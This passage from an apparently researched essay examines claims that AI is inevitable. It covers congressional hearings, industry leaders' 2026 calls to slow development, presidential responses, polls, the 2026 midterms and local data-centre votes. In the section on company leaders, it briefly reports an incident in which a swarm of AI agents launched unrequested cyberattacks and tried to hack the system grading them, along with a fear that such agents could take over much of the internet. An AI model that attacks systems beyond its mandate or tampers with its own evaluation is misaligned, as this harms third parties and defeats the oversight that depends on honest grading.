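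Leach concludes that Blumenthal's belief in inevitability kept him from considering laws to slow AI down. That may be too harsh, because his complaint about missing law enforcers is also an argument for having some. His remark was correct as a prediction, since no pause followed. But it was odd for him to predict that nobody would act, because as chairman of a Senate subcommittee he was one of the few people who could.

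She also thinks that believing in inevitability makes a legislator's job easier. If nothing can change a technology's path, nobody has to do the hard work of writing laws to change it. She quotes Michael Rothschild, who made a similar argument about capitalism: "being for or against a natural phenomenon is a waste of time".

### How much the hearings prove

Leach did all the coding herself and doesn't report how many passages fell under each theme. She gives examples of the inevitability theme from only two industry witnesses, Dally and Altman, and in Altman's case she had to infer it. The examples show that the idea came up in the hearings, but not how often it came up in 15 hours of testimony.

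A second reader would help if the two agreed more often than they would by chance. If each reader labelled a fifth of the passages "inevitability" at random, they would still agree about 68 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), so 80 percent agreement would be only 12 percentage points above chance.

Leach is open about her point of view. She puts "(Mis)Understandings" in her title, quotes a description of AI as a marketing term, and looks for beliefs that serve the industry. Her account of who spoke is also unreliable. She describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but 21 people testified, and ten of 21 is slightly less than half. She also lists Bengio as partly from the industry, although he had publicly asked it to pause.

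Her quotations also don't establish that senators learned this language from executives. Booker used the genie metaphor two hearings before Dally did. People who want to slow AI down can also describe it as an outside force. Russell, an academic who had signed the pause letter, estimated that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion and called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward".

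### From "whether" to "how soon"

Sociologists call this way of talking a discourse of inevitability. Paul Leonardi, who studies technology in organisations, used the phrase to describe how some managers justify a change by saying that new technology makes it unavoidable. Employees can then discuss how to adapt, but not whether to make the change.

To make AI seem unstoppable, people first leave out those who build it. They compare it to an escaped genie or the pull of a magnet, although companies decide to spend billions of dollars on data centres. Once nobody appears to be deciding anything, asking whether AI should be built sounds pointless. The remaining questions are how soon it will come, which country will have it first and how everyone else should adjust. Anyone who still asks whether it should be built may look ignorant or hostile to progress.

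Leach takes an example of this from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In the 1950s, researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester, which large farms could afford more easily than small ones. An estimated 32,000 jobs in the tomato industry disappeared. An organisation representing farm workers sued university officials for spending tax money on a machine that benefited a few private interests. The workers were asking who should gain from public research, but many people dismissed them as "antitechnology". Winner also argued that people have the most freedom to choose when a technology is new, before they have invested money and built habits around it. If he is right, the questions lawmakers ask at their first hearings matter a great deal.

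*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains why such talk about AGI can last so long. What the paper calls deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so hardly anyone can check the promise now, whereas ordinary hype is about a product that people can soon try and be disappointed by. A company that promises a better insulin will struggle to recover if it fails, but a company that promises AGI can change the date or the definition. The paper cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI partly as a system that generates at least $100 billion in profits.

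According to Belsunces Gonçalves, people who promote AGI describe it as near when they want investors to hurry and governments to stay out of the way, and as distant to excuse not having delivered it yet. Their promises of abundance also make the future seem unavoidable and resistance seem futile.

In his theoretical paper, Belsunces Gonçalves interprets statements by prominent people but does not test whether anyone who heard them gave up resisting. Some of the promises are easier to check than he suggests. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 percent, and Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, said in 2025 that AGI would begin to arrive in 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves counts fears of extinction, as well as hopes of abundance, as part of deep hype. His theory may explain why both attract attention, but it can't show whether either is justified.

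### "They're doing it, so we have to do it"

A speaker can admit that the United States could stop building AI and still say that stopping would be useless because China would continue. Dally warned the senators to preserve "the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who runs the company Deep Media, cautioned them against copying China's regulations, and Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that strengthens open markets and democracy against the Chinese system. Whether or not this reasoning is sound, in a debate it makes any American rule that slows AI look like it helps China.

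Leach sees a contradiction in the industry's position, because its witnesses describe AI as inevitable but also as so fragile that strict rules would make it stagnate. Both claims can be true if a rival country would build advanced AI whatever Congress does, since Congress could still determine whether Americans build it first. But anyone who makes this argument accepts that laws can affect AI, and has to explain why they could slow American companies but an international agreement could never slow Chinese ones.

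The public seems less persuaded by this argument than politicians are. In the October 2026 AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she didn't understand why Americans couldn't be more humane about AI than to say, "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

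Ron Theusch, the truck driver who worried about self-driving trucks, sounded more resigned. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. "It's going to evolve." One driver in Minnesota probably can't do much about AI, but a senator or the head of an AI company who talks like this has more influence over it.

### People who mean it

Not every claim of inevitability is a sales pitch. Vinge made such a claim in 1993, when he had no AI company to promote. Booker doesn't sell AI either, and executives aren't the only people who say what he said. Even someone who profits from a belief can hold it sincerely and can be right.

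Some people want others to prepare for powerful AI, so they say that it is coming. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". He said he hoped to "jolt people awake", and complained that many American policymakers seemed to think there was nothing to worry about. He called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He thought the rite of passage was unavoidable but that people could influence how it ends.

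Amodei was like a forecaster who warns of a hurricane so that people will board up their windows. But a forecaster can't change the hurricane's path, and Amodei runs one of the companies whose decisions he was predicting.

Critics who dismiss AI as hype may also discourage preparation. Leach writes that language models only copy and predict, however large they become, and that the technology will never live up to the industry's promises. AI systems have since solved famous mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so the claim that they only copy is hard to defend. A lawmaker who agreed with Leach might still pass good laws on the issues that concern her, which include discrimination, energy use and the collection of personal data, but would see no reason to prepare for superintelligence. A lawmaker who thought superintelligence was unstoppable, and concluded that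 laws were useless, would not prepare for it either.

### What company leaders said in 2026

Quartz summarised Amodei's January essay as making the uncomfortable argument that the prize is so attractive that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down. Eight months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

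He gave two reasons for the change. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. There had also been an incident in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Little damage resulted, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

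1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

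Amodei also said that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He did not say that a pause had been impossible. He gave this account three years later, but it shows that someone could oppose the 2023 pause without believing that AI could not be stopped.

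Altman's language changed too. In 2023 he had offered the Senate a choice between two ways of releasing powerful AI, but now he was also talking about how fast to build it. On 12 September he said that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside to deal with safety (Oreskovic, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026). He later said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but added that pacing is not stopping (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026).

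Two other executives, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, played down the danger of runaway AI and said each company was responsible for the safety of its own products, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

The leaders who changed their views now claim less firmly that nobody can slow AI, but they still claim as firmly as before that nobody can stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a pause as both infeasible and undesirable. These are separate objections, and someone who considers a pause undesirable has little reason to find out whether it is feasible. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he regards stopping as a real choice for his company, though not for the world.

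His critics suspected other motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but wrote that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and that regulation can change what companies find profitable. He objected to letting the industry set its own pace, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead can benefit if everybody slows down equally. Executives can profit both from calling AI unstoppable and from calling for a slowdown, so we can't tell which claim is true from their interests alone.

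Two executives are also too few to show how the whole industry talks. A better test would be to collect every passage about the pace of AI from the 2023 and recent hearings, remove the names and dates, and have several people code them.

### The president's answer

Trump rejected an AI slowdown days after CEOs called for one. On 13 September he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China, and that his allies consider the CEOs' fears overblown or self-serving.

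Rugaber and colleagues report that on 29 September Trump said, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot." He was saying that the United States shouldn't slow down, because it is ahead and wants to stay there, even though "can't" sounds like a claim of inevitability. He had just promised that he would "never stifle" the technology, and that promise makes sense only if he could stifle it. Unlike a claim that AI can't be stopped, his position gives opponents something to argue with.

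His actions were also less absolute than his words. The same day, he and a large group of AI executives signed a voluntary accord that includes internal and external reviews of the technology. Amodei writes that the White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This suggests that the government thinks at least some agreements with a rival could work.

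### Officials who feel unprepared

Local officials, as well as Congress and the White House, make some of the decisions about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022, and 504 in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
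|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The second survey took place around the time of the first Senate hearing. Most of these officials did not think rules were pointless, whatever they had heard about AI being impossible to stop. But Hatz and colleagues did not ask whether anyone could stop AI, and an official who thinks nobody can might still want to regulate how companies use it. The most popular measures were of this kind. Eighty percent of officials favoured stricter data privacy rules, 76 percent favoured retraining for workers, and 72 percent favoured regulation to make sure that AI systems in use are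 safe, robust and fair. Only 24 percent thought a universal basic income would be beneficial, while 58 percent disagreed.

Fifty-two percent of the officials said they were not well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 30 percent said they were. This may be partly because 57 percent thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years, which would give them little reason to study the subject. Some of them were probably wrong. Local governments in the United States often decide whether a company may build a data centre, and by the autumn of 2026 data centres had become a prominent issue in major election campaigns.

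## Why does worry so rarely become political action?

In an autumn 2024 survey, 43 percent of people said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3 percent did. Social scientists say such gaps may arise because people leave the work to others, have more pressing worries or lose interest, or because political parties see nothing to gain from taking a side. Each of these explains some of the inaction on AI. But American voters did act on one part of the subject in November 2026, when they backed limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

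### From saying to signing

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey experiment with 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. It ran from 10 October to 4 November 2024, the day before the US presidential election.

The researchers first asked factual questions and offered money for correct answers. About 12 percent of people knew roughly how many industrial robots their country had for every 1,000 workers, and most guessed too high. Only 24 percent knew that language models such as ChatGPT work by prediction, when the other options were a fixed set of rules and a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain. Random guessing would have produced 33 percent correct answers, so many people probably had a definite but wrong idea of how these models work.

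Among the 3,304 survey respondents who did not read a political message, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. When the researchers offered them three petitions on Change.org, 45 percent were willing to sign one. Seventeen percent chose a petition to protect workers from AI and automation, 12 percent one to promote the technology, and 16 percent one that asked for both.

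Across the whole sample, 43 percent said they were willing to sign and about 3 percent signed, or roughly one in 14 of those willing. The difference between the share of people who say they will do something and the share who do it is called the intention-action gap, and here it was about 40 percentage points.

The survey's design explains some of that gap. Battiston and colleagues wanted to put the petition link next to the question about signing, but the polling company did not allow it, so the link came on the final screen. By then people had answered many more questions, and they still had to open another website and sign the petition publicly. Some will have forgotten their choice or wanted to finish. Giving half the participants the link immediately would show how much the delay mattered.

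Saying yes also took no effort, and some people were more serious about it than others. Those who preferred the optimistic petition made up about 27 percent of the willing people in the group that read no message, but only 12 percent of everyone who signed. The share for the balanced petition rose from about 36 percent of the willing people to 52 percent of the signatures.

Three percent is still a lot of people. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate across the whole population would produce 6.8 million signatures in the United States, 3.3 million in Germany and 1.8 million in Italy.

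### Three political statements

Before asking about intervention and petitions, the researchers gave most participants a statement by an invented politician. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic version, he predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, he called the future uncertain and promised to do both. The table shows how each group differed, in percentage points, from the people who read no statement.

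| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

The pessimistic statement persuaded people that politicians should do something, but it did not make them any more willing to sign.

The claim in the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, rests on the optimistic and balanced statements, not on the pessimistic one, which is closest to what a politician who wanted to restrain AI would say. The claim is also about what people said they would do, because the researchers could not match the signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read.

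The claim that political talk discourages worried people from acting on their worries looks even weaker when the petitions are considered separately. The optimistic statement mainly reduced willingness to sign the pessimistic petition, by 2.3 points. This may be ordinary persuasion, since people who have just read that AI will create jobs have less reason to ask for protection from it. The balanced statement's 3.5-point reduction came almost entirely from the petition to promote AI, so it doesn't show that worried people were discouraged either.

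Tiredness could also have affected the results. Participants who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could go on, and about 41 percent made at least one mistake. The comparison group did none of this. If the extra work made people less willing to sign, it would have lowered willingness in all three groups that read a statement, and the pessimistic message might have raised it just enough to hide the effect. A comparison group that read a speech about something else would have shown whether this happened.

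The statements tended to weaken the opinions people already had. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic. The pessimistic one increased concern about jobs, mostly among people who had been optimistic. The drop in willingness to sign came from people with no clear opinion beforehand. People who knew little about AI did not react noticeably differently from people who knew more, which counts against the idea that ignorance explains their response.

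In Battiston and colleagues' results, all three statements slightly increased support for redistribution, and probably for regulating big technology companies as well, although they say in their discussion that the statements did not increase demand for either.

About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on policy preferences. The follow-up was too small to rule out a lasting effect. If all the groups shrank in proportion, a simple comparison would have detected the full 6.7-point effect of the pessimistic statement about 78 percent of the time, but an effect half that size only about 28 percent. It would still be surprising if one short text had changed people's politics for months, particularly since Donald Trump won an election and the German government collapsed between the two surveys.

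Half the people in the follow-up said they had become politically active on the subject or would do so in future. They mostly meant talking to family, friends and colleagues.

### Leaving it to others

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to pursue an interest all their members share. If a campaign wins a law that makes AI safer, people who stayed at home benefit as much as the campaigners, and one more campaigner hardly changes the chance of winning. A selfish person therefore does better to free ride by leaving the effort to others. Olson thought this problem was easier to overcome for small groups and for groups that offer something only members receive, such as a trade union's legal help.

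Free riding gives companies an advantage over the public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would cost five AI companies $1 billion each and benefit 250 million adults by $40 each. The public would gain $10 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion, so the law looks worthwhile. But each company would pay a team of lobbyists to save $1 billion, whereas few people would give up a weekend for $40.

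In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Davide Cantoni and colleagues describe an experiment with students in Hong Kong. Before a pro-democracy march in 2016, they asked the students whether they planned to go and how many of their fellow students they expected to join. They then told some of the students how many others planned to go. Those who learned that more students planned to go than they had expected became less likely to march, and those who learned that fewer did became more likely to.

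That is good evidence that people sometimes free ride, but Olson's theory predicts too much inaction. One vote almost never decides a national election, yet millions of people vote. Many consider it a duty or enjoy doing it with others. The theory also overstates the companies' influence. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that well-funded groups campaigning for faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

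Free riding could explain part of the fall from 43 percent to 3 percent, since people have little reason to sign when they know thousands of others can. But signing takes only a minute or two, so even a small benefit would make it worthwhile. The delayed link and polite answers seem at least as likely to explain most of the fall.

### A limited amount of worry, or of attention

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. She drew on research with Argentine farmers, whose worry about one kind of risk fell as their worry about another rose. If she was right, a war or a rise in food prices would make people worry less about AI even if nothing about AI had changed.

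The COVID-19 pandemic was a severe test because it gave almost everyone a large new worry at the same time. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed British residents about climate change in April 2019 and surveyed the same people again in June 2020. In a 2021 article, they reported little sign that belief in climate change or concern about it had fallen.

Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues later distinguished worry from attention in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (2023). As people paid more attention to the pandemic, they paid less to climate change but did not worry about it less. This makes sense, since people can stay worried about one threat while reading about another.

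American opinion on AI fits the second version. Worry about AI rose in 2026 even though the country was also dealing with high prices and a war with Iran. But an election forces people to choose between issues, and most people put other issues ahead of AI.

That matters because legislators also have limited time. A senator who hears from a thousand people about medical bills and from ten about AI will work on medical bills, even if all thousand would tell a pollster they were worried about AI.

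### Interest that fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in American politics. It has five stages:

1. Experts know about a problem, but the public does not.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem.
3. People learn what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
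4. They become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals, but the agencies and laws created in the second stage often survive.

The first stage describes the singularity fairly well from Good's papers to the release of ChatGPT, but the cycle fits poorly after that. Concern has risen for four years with no sign of the fourth stage, when interest declines, and few people have shown the cheerful confidence that Downs expected in the second. Downs did not say how long each stage lasts, so a believer in the cycle can always reply that the decline has yet to come.

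Data centres match the early stages better. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says they were practically a non-issue as recently as 2025. By November 2026 communities were voting to ban them, and an industry official was already warning that those communities would lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies. Downs thought this kind of cost would reduce people's enthusiasm.

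If interest does fade, the laws passed before then will matter a great deal because they can outlast it. Americans passed many of their main environmental laws within a few years around 1970, and these stayed in force after attention moved elsewhere. Anyone who wants rules for superintelligence might do better to win a modest law while people are paying attention than to wait for complete agreement.

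### Parties with nothing to gain

In 2024, voters who worried about AI had hardly anyone to vote for. Battiston and colleagues found that AI and automation did not feature prominently in parties' programmes or social media posts in either Europe or the United States. They suggest that parties had good reasons for this. Populist parties look for divisive issues, but reading about AI drew people towards the middle. Traditional centre-left and centre-right parties usually offer more redistribution or different regulation, but warnings about AI did little to increase demand for either. Parties also did not know whom to court, because nobody knew who would eventually win or lose from the technology.

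Other researchers they cite found that promising to protect workers from AI wins a candidate less support than promising to protect them from foreign competition. A politician has somebody to blame when a factory moves to Mexico, but it is harder to campaign against a machine that makes a department slightly more productive, so that it hires nobody new for three years.

This explanation can become circular. Parties ignore an issue because voters rank it low, and voters rank it low partly because no party talks about it. A party that raised the issue might find more demand than the polls had suggested. Many Democrats tried this with data centres in 2026.

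### How much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms

AI ranked low among most voters' concerns. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) names the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as voters' main priorities. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy.

How low AI ranks among voters' concerns depends on the question asked. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) collects several polls from before the election. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Brent Buchanan, the head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, on what voters said after the election. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports results from exit polls, which question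 people as they vote.

| Poll | What people were judging | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October, 1,119 adults | Which issues were among the most important in their vote | AI 35%, Iran war 64%, economy 85% |
| Gallup, 1–19 October, registered voters | Whether an issue was extremely important to their vote | Data centre construction 30%, Iran 47% |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | AI data centres 3% |
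| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | AI 1%, the lowest of all the options |
| CBS News exit polls | Whether AI data centres were a major factor in their vote | More than half |

These results are compatible because the AP-NORC poll let people name as many issues as they liked. The percentages for the five issues EconoTimes lists add up to 337, so the average person named more than three of them. A voter could be angry about data centres, count them as a major factor and still tell NBC that the economy came first.

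Reason points out that the categories also overlap. Voters' main complaint about data centres is that they may raise electricity prices, and the most common top concern in the NBC poll was the cost of living. Some of the anger about data centres must therefore be counted under that answer. Reason supports building data centres, so it had no motive to exaggerate the opposition.

Local votes on data centres are the clearest evidence that worry can become law. Voters considered 41 measures, most of them bans, temporary halts or tighter zoning rules, and Mills reports that opponents of development won 40. These voters were not a random sample of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where many residents already object.

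Candidates noticed voters' worry about data centres. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements mentioning data centres, and that Democrats outspent Republicans on them by more than three to one. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. David Crowley, the Democrat who won in Wisconsin, first opposed a moratorium, then accepted one after his Republican opponent attacked him for being too soft.

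It is harder to say whether Democrats gained votes by taking a side. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) describes a poll in which they had a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in contested areas, but the group that released it campaigns on climate change. CBS News found that most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats. But if Democrats won 55 percent of all votes and opinions on data centres had no influence, they would also win 55 percent of the votes of data centre opponents. Most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby, and most of them still voted Republican.

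Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes a similar mistake. It notes that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records of supporting rapid AI development. We can't learn anything from this without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had the same record. Many may have, since Newsweek's own scores place the average Republican in Congress on the side of data centres.

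However, Democrats who put data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who did not, Reason reports. It suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue no longer distinguished the parties. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to run these advertisements. Nobody assigned the advertisements at random, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

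Except on data centres, the parties still differ little on AI policy. Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (strongly in favour), and the average Republican and the average Democrat were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A voter who cared most about superintelligence would have had trouble choosing between the parties on that issue.

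In *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, Mousicos (2026) reports that 58 percent of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. She suggested that such fears might influence the election, but there is no sign that they changed many votes, except perhaps by adding to a general unease. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in a Newsweek discussion that voters were not angry about one specific thing AI had done, but "felt like the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control".

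### Petitions and protests

Campaigns about superintelligence itself are still small. A March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause gathered more than 30,000 signatures. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement has more than 100,000 signatures from around the world, which is large for a petition about AI but less than a fiftieth of what Battiston and colleagues' 3 percent would produce in the United States alone.

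Their petitions were about jobs, which may be an easier subject. But their participants were also shown a petition, and most people never see one about superintelligence. *Voice and Equality* (1995), a study of political participation in the United States by Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady, gives three reasons why people stay out of politics: they can't take part, they don't want to, or nobody has asked them. The third is the easiest to fix. Since most people are never asked to sign, a low number of signatures is weak evidence of indifference.

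Street protests have been even smaller. About 60 people demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, and a couple of hundred marched past several AI companies' offices in London in February 2026. By comparison, organisers estimated that 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in 1970. Protesting takes more time than signing, and people who believe that nobody can stop AI have another reason to stay at home.

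Political influence depends on more than numbers. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies asked for help in preparing to slow down. They were few, but they knew the technology and their employers needed them. Two months later, the heads of several of those companies were publicly calling for a slower pace, though it is hard to know how much the employees contributed to that.

### What governments have done

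Some governments have acted without waiting for mass protests. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, which imposes duties on the makers of the most capable general models. In 2025 California required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The US Congress has still not passed a general law on AI. Shortly before the midterms, Republicans proposed a bill to stop households paying for the power lines that data centres need, but even that failed. Its sponsor, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, then lost his seat, according to Newsweek.

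International promises have been weaker. On 9 November 2026, France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They agreed to warn one another about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the document sets no deadlines and no shared limit on acceptable risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

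Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for the risks of AI, supported by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), though he can't compel them to agree.

Olson's argument applies to countries as well as people, since each country would like the others to show restraint. But only a few countries are close to building superintelligence, and small groups cooperate more easily. An agreement between the United States and China would do more than one among a hundred other countries, which is why their absence from the Paris Call matters so much.

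### Why people fight data centres

The Quinnipiac professor Tamilla Triantoro said in a comment quoted by EconoTimes that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address." Quinnipiac's September poll found 72 percent of Americans opposed to an AI data centre in their own community and 21 percent in favour. A data centre is a large building with a developer, a planned site and a date for the public hearing. Residents know roughly what it would do to them because they have lived near warehouses and factories. Superintelligence has no planned site or public hearing, and people have no similar experience to help them judge what it would do to them.

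Neighbours also know whom to persuade. A town council or planning board can refuse permission, and its members live nearby and want to be re-elected. If it refuses, the neighbours know they have won. Someone who wants to prevent superintelligence would have to influence several companies and at least two governments, and could not be sure for years whether the effort had worked.

Free riding is less of a problem in a local campaign, because each person's effort makes more difference and neighbours will notice who came to the meeting. Suppose that 50 residents campaign against a data centre and together raise the chance of stopping it by 20 percentage points, or 0.4 points each. If stopping it is worth $10,000 to a resident in lower bills and a quieter home, each resident's effort is worth $40 to them. In the earlier example of a million people preparing for the singularity, a good outcome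 was worth $10 million to each person, but their own effort was worth only 50 cents to them. The local campaigner's effort is therefore worth 80 times as much, even though the campaigner has a thousandth as much at stake.

The damage from data centres is also easy to picture, and people can understand a water shortage without a theory of intelligence. Clayton Tucker, whom Texans elected as agriculture commissioner in November, told the Associated Press that his promise to fight data centres was critical to his victory. Everywhere he went, ranchers were worried about their shrinking water supplies.

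A survey of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries gives some support to this explanation. The polling company Mandate conducted it, and the online magazine Social Europe described the results. Sixty-three percent of Americans said that a data centre next door would be bad news. The European figures were between a third and a half of that, and Europe has fewer gigantic data centres to fight over. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41 and 45 percent of people were neutral about the merits of AI or did not know what to think. These countries differ from the United States in many other ways, so the survey can't show that local building projects made Americans more hostile.

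Social Europe calls AI a "low-salience but high-intensity issue", meaning that a party can't build a coalition on it but can easily lose one over it. This described data centres reasonably well in most of the United States until 2026. Superintelligence may be more likely to follow the same path if campaigners can connect it to decisions that people already know how to influence. Decisions about data centres are an obvious candidate, since companies need data centres to train more powerful models. A few local bans will mostly move construction elsewhere, but restrictions in many states could make training slower and more expensive.

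However, the neighbours' demands are much easier to meet than those of people who fear superintelligence. ABC News reports that two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked for clear rules. Governor-elect Crowley was considering whether to make developers disclose their water and energy use and protect households from the cost of the electricity. A company could do all of this and win over most of a town without changing the model it trains.

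## What has led people to consider distant consequences?

A talk, a few headlines or a letter to a child can make people take a distant danger more seriously, at least briefly. Researchers have had much less success getting people to rank such a danger above nearer problems or work to prevent it, and few have checked whether any change lasted. Governments and companies acted in time to protect the ozone layer and fix the year 2000 computer bug. In both cases they had a definite task and a remedy that worked, which is only partly true of AI.

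### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes about why superintelligence could wipe out humanity, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions. Before and after the event, the audience could say in an anonymous survey how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent among the 89 people who answered both times.

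The rise in the median from 50 to 70 percent makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and 50 and 70 are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, 40 to 60 percent and 60 to 80 percent. If the share of an audience choosing a range above 60 percent grows from 49 to 51 percent, the median jumps by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times.

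| How much they had heard about the risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their minds most, probably because the arguments were new to them. They also became much more confident in their answers after only an hour, which is a little worrying. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but we can't conclude much from ten people.

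The speaker and the moderator ran this survey themselves, without a comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters asked about the same statement in 2023. Kestin and Soares did not survey anyone again, so the effect could have disappeared within a week.

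### Warnings and headlines

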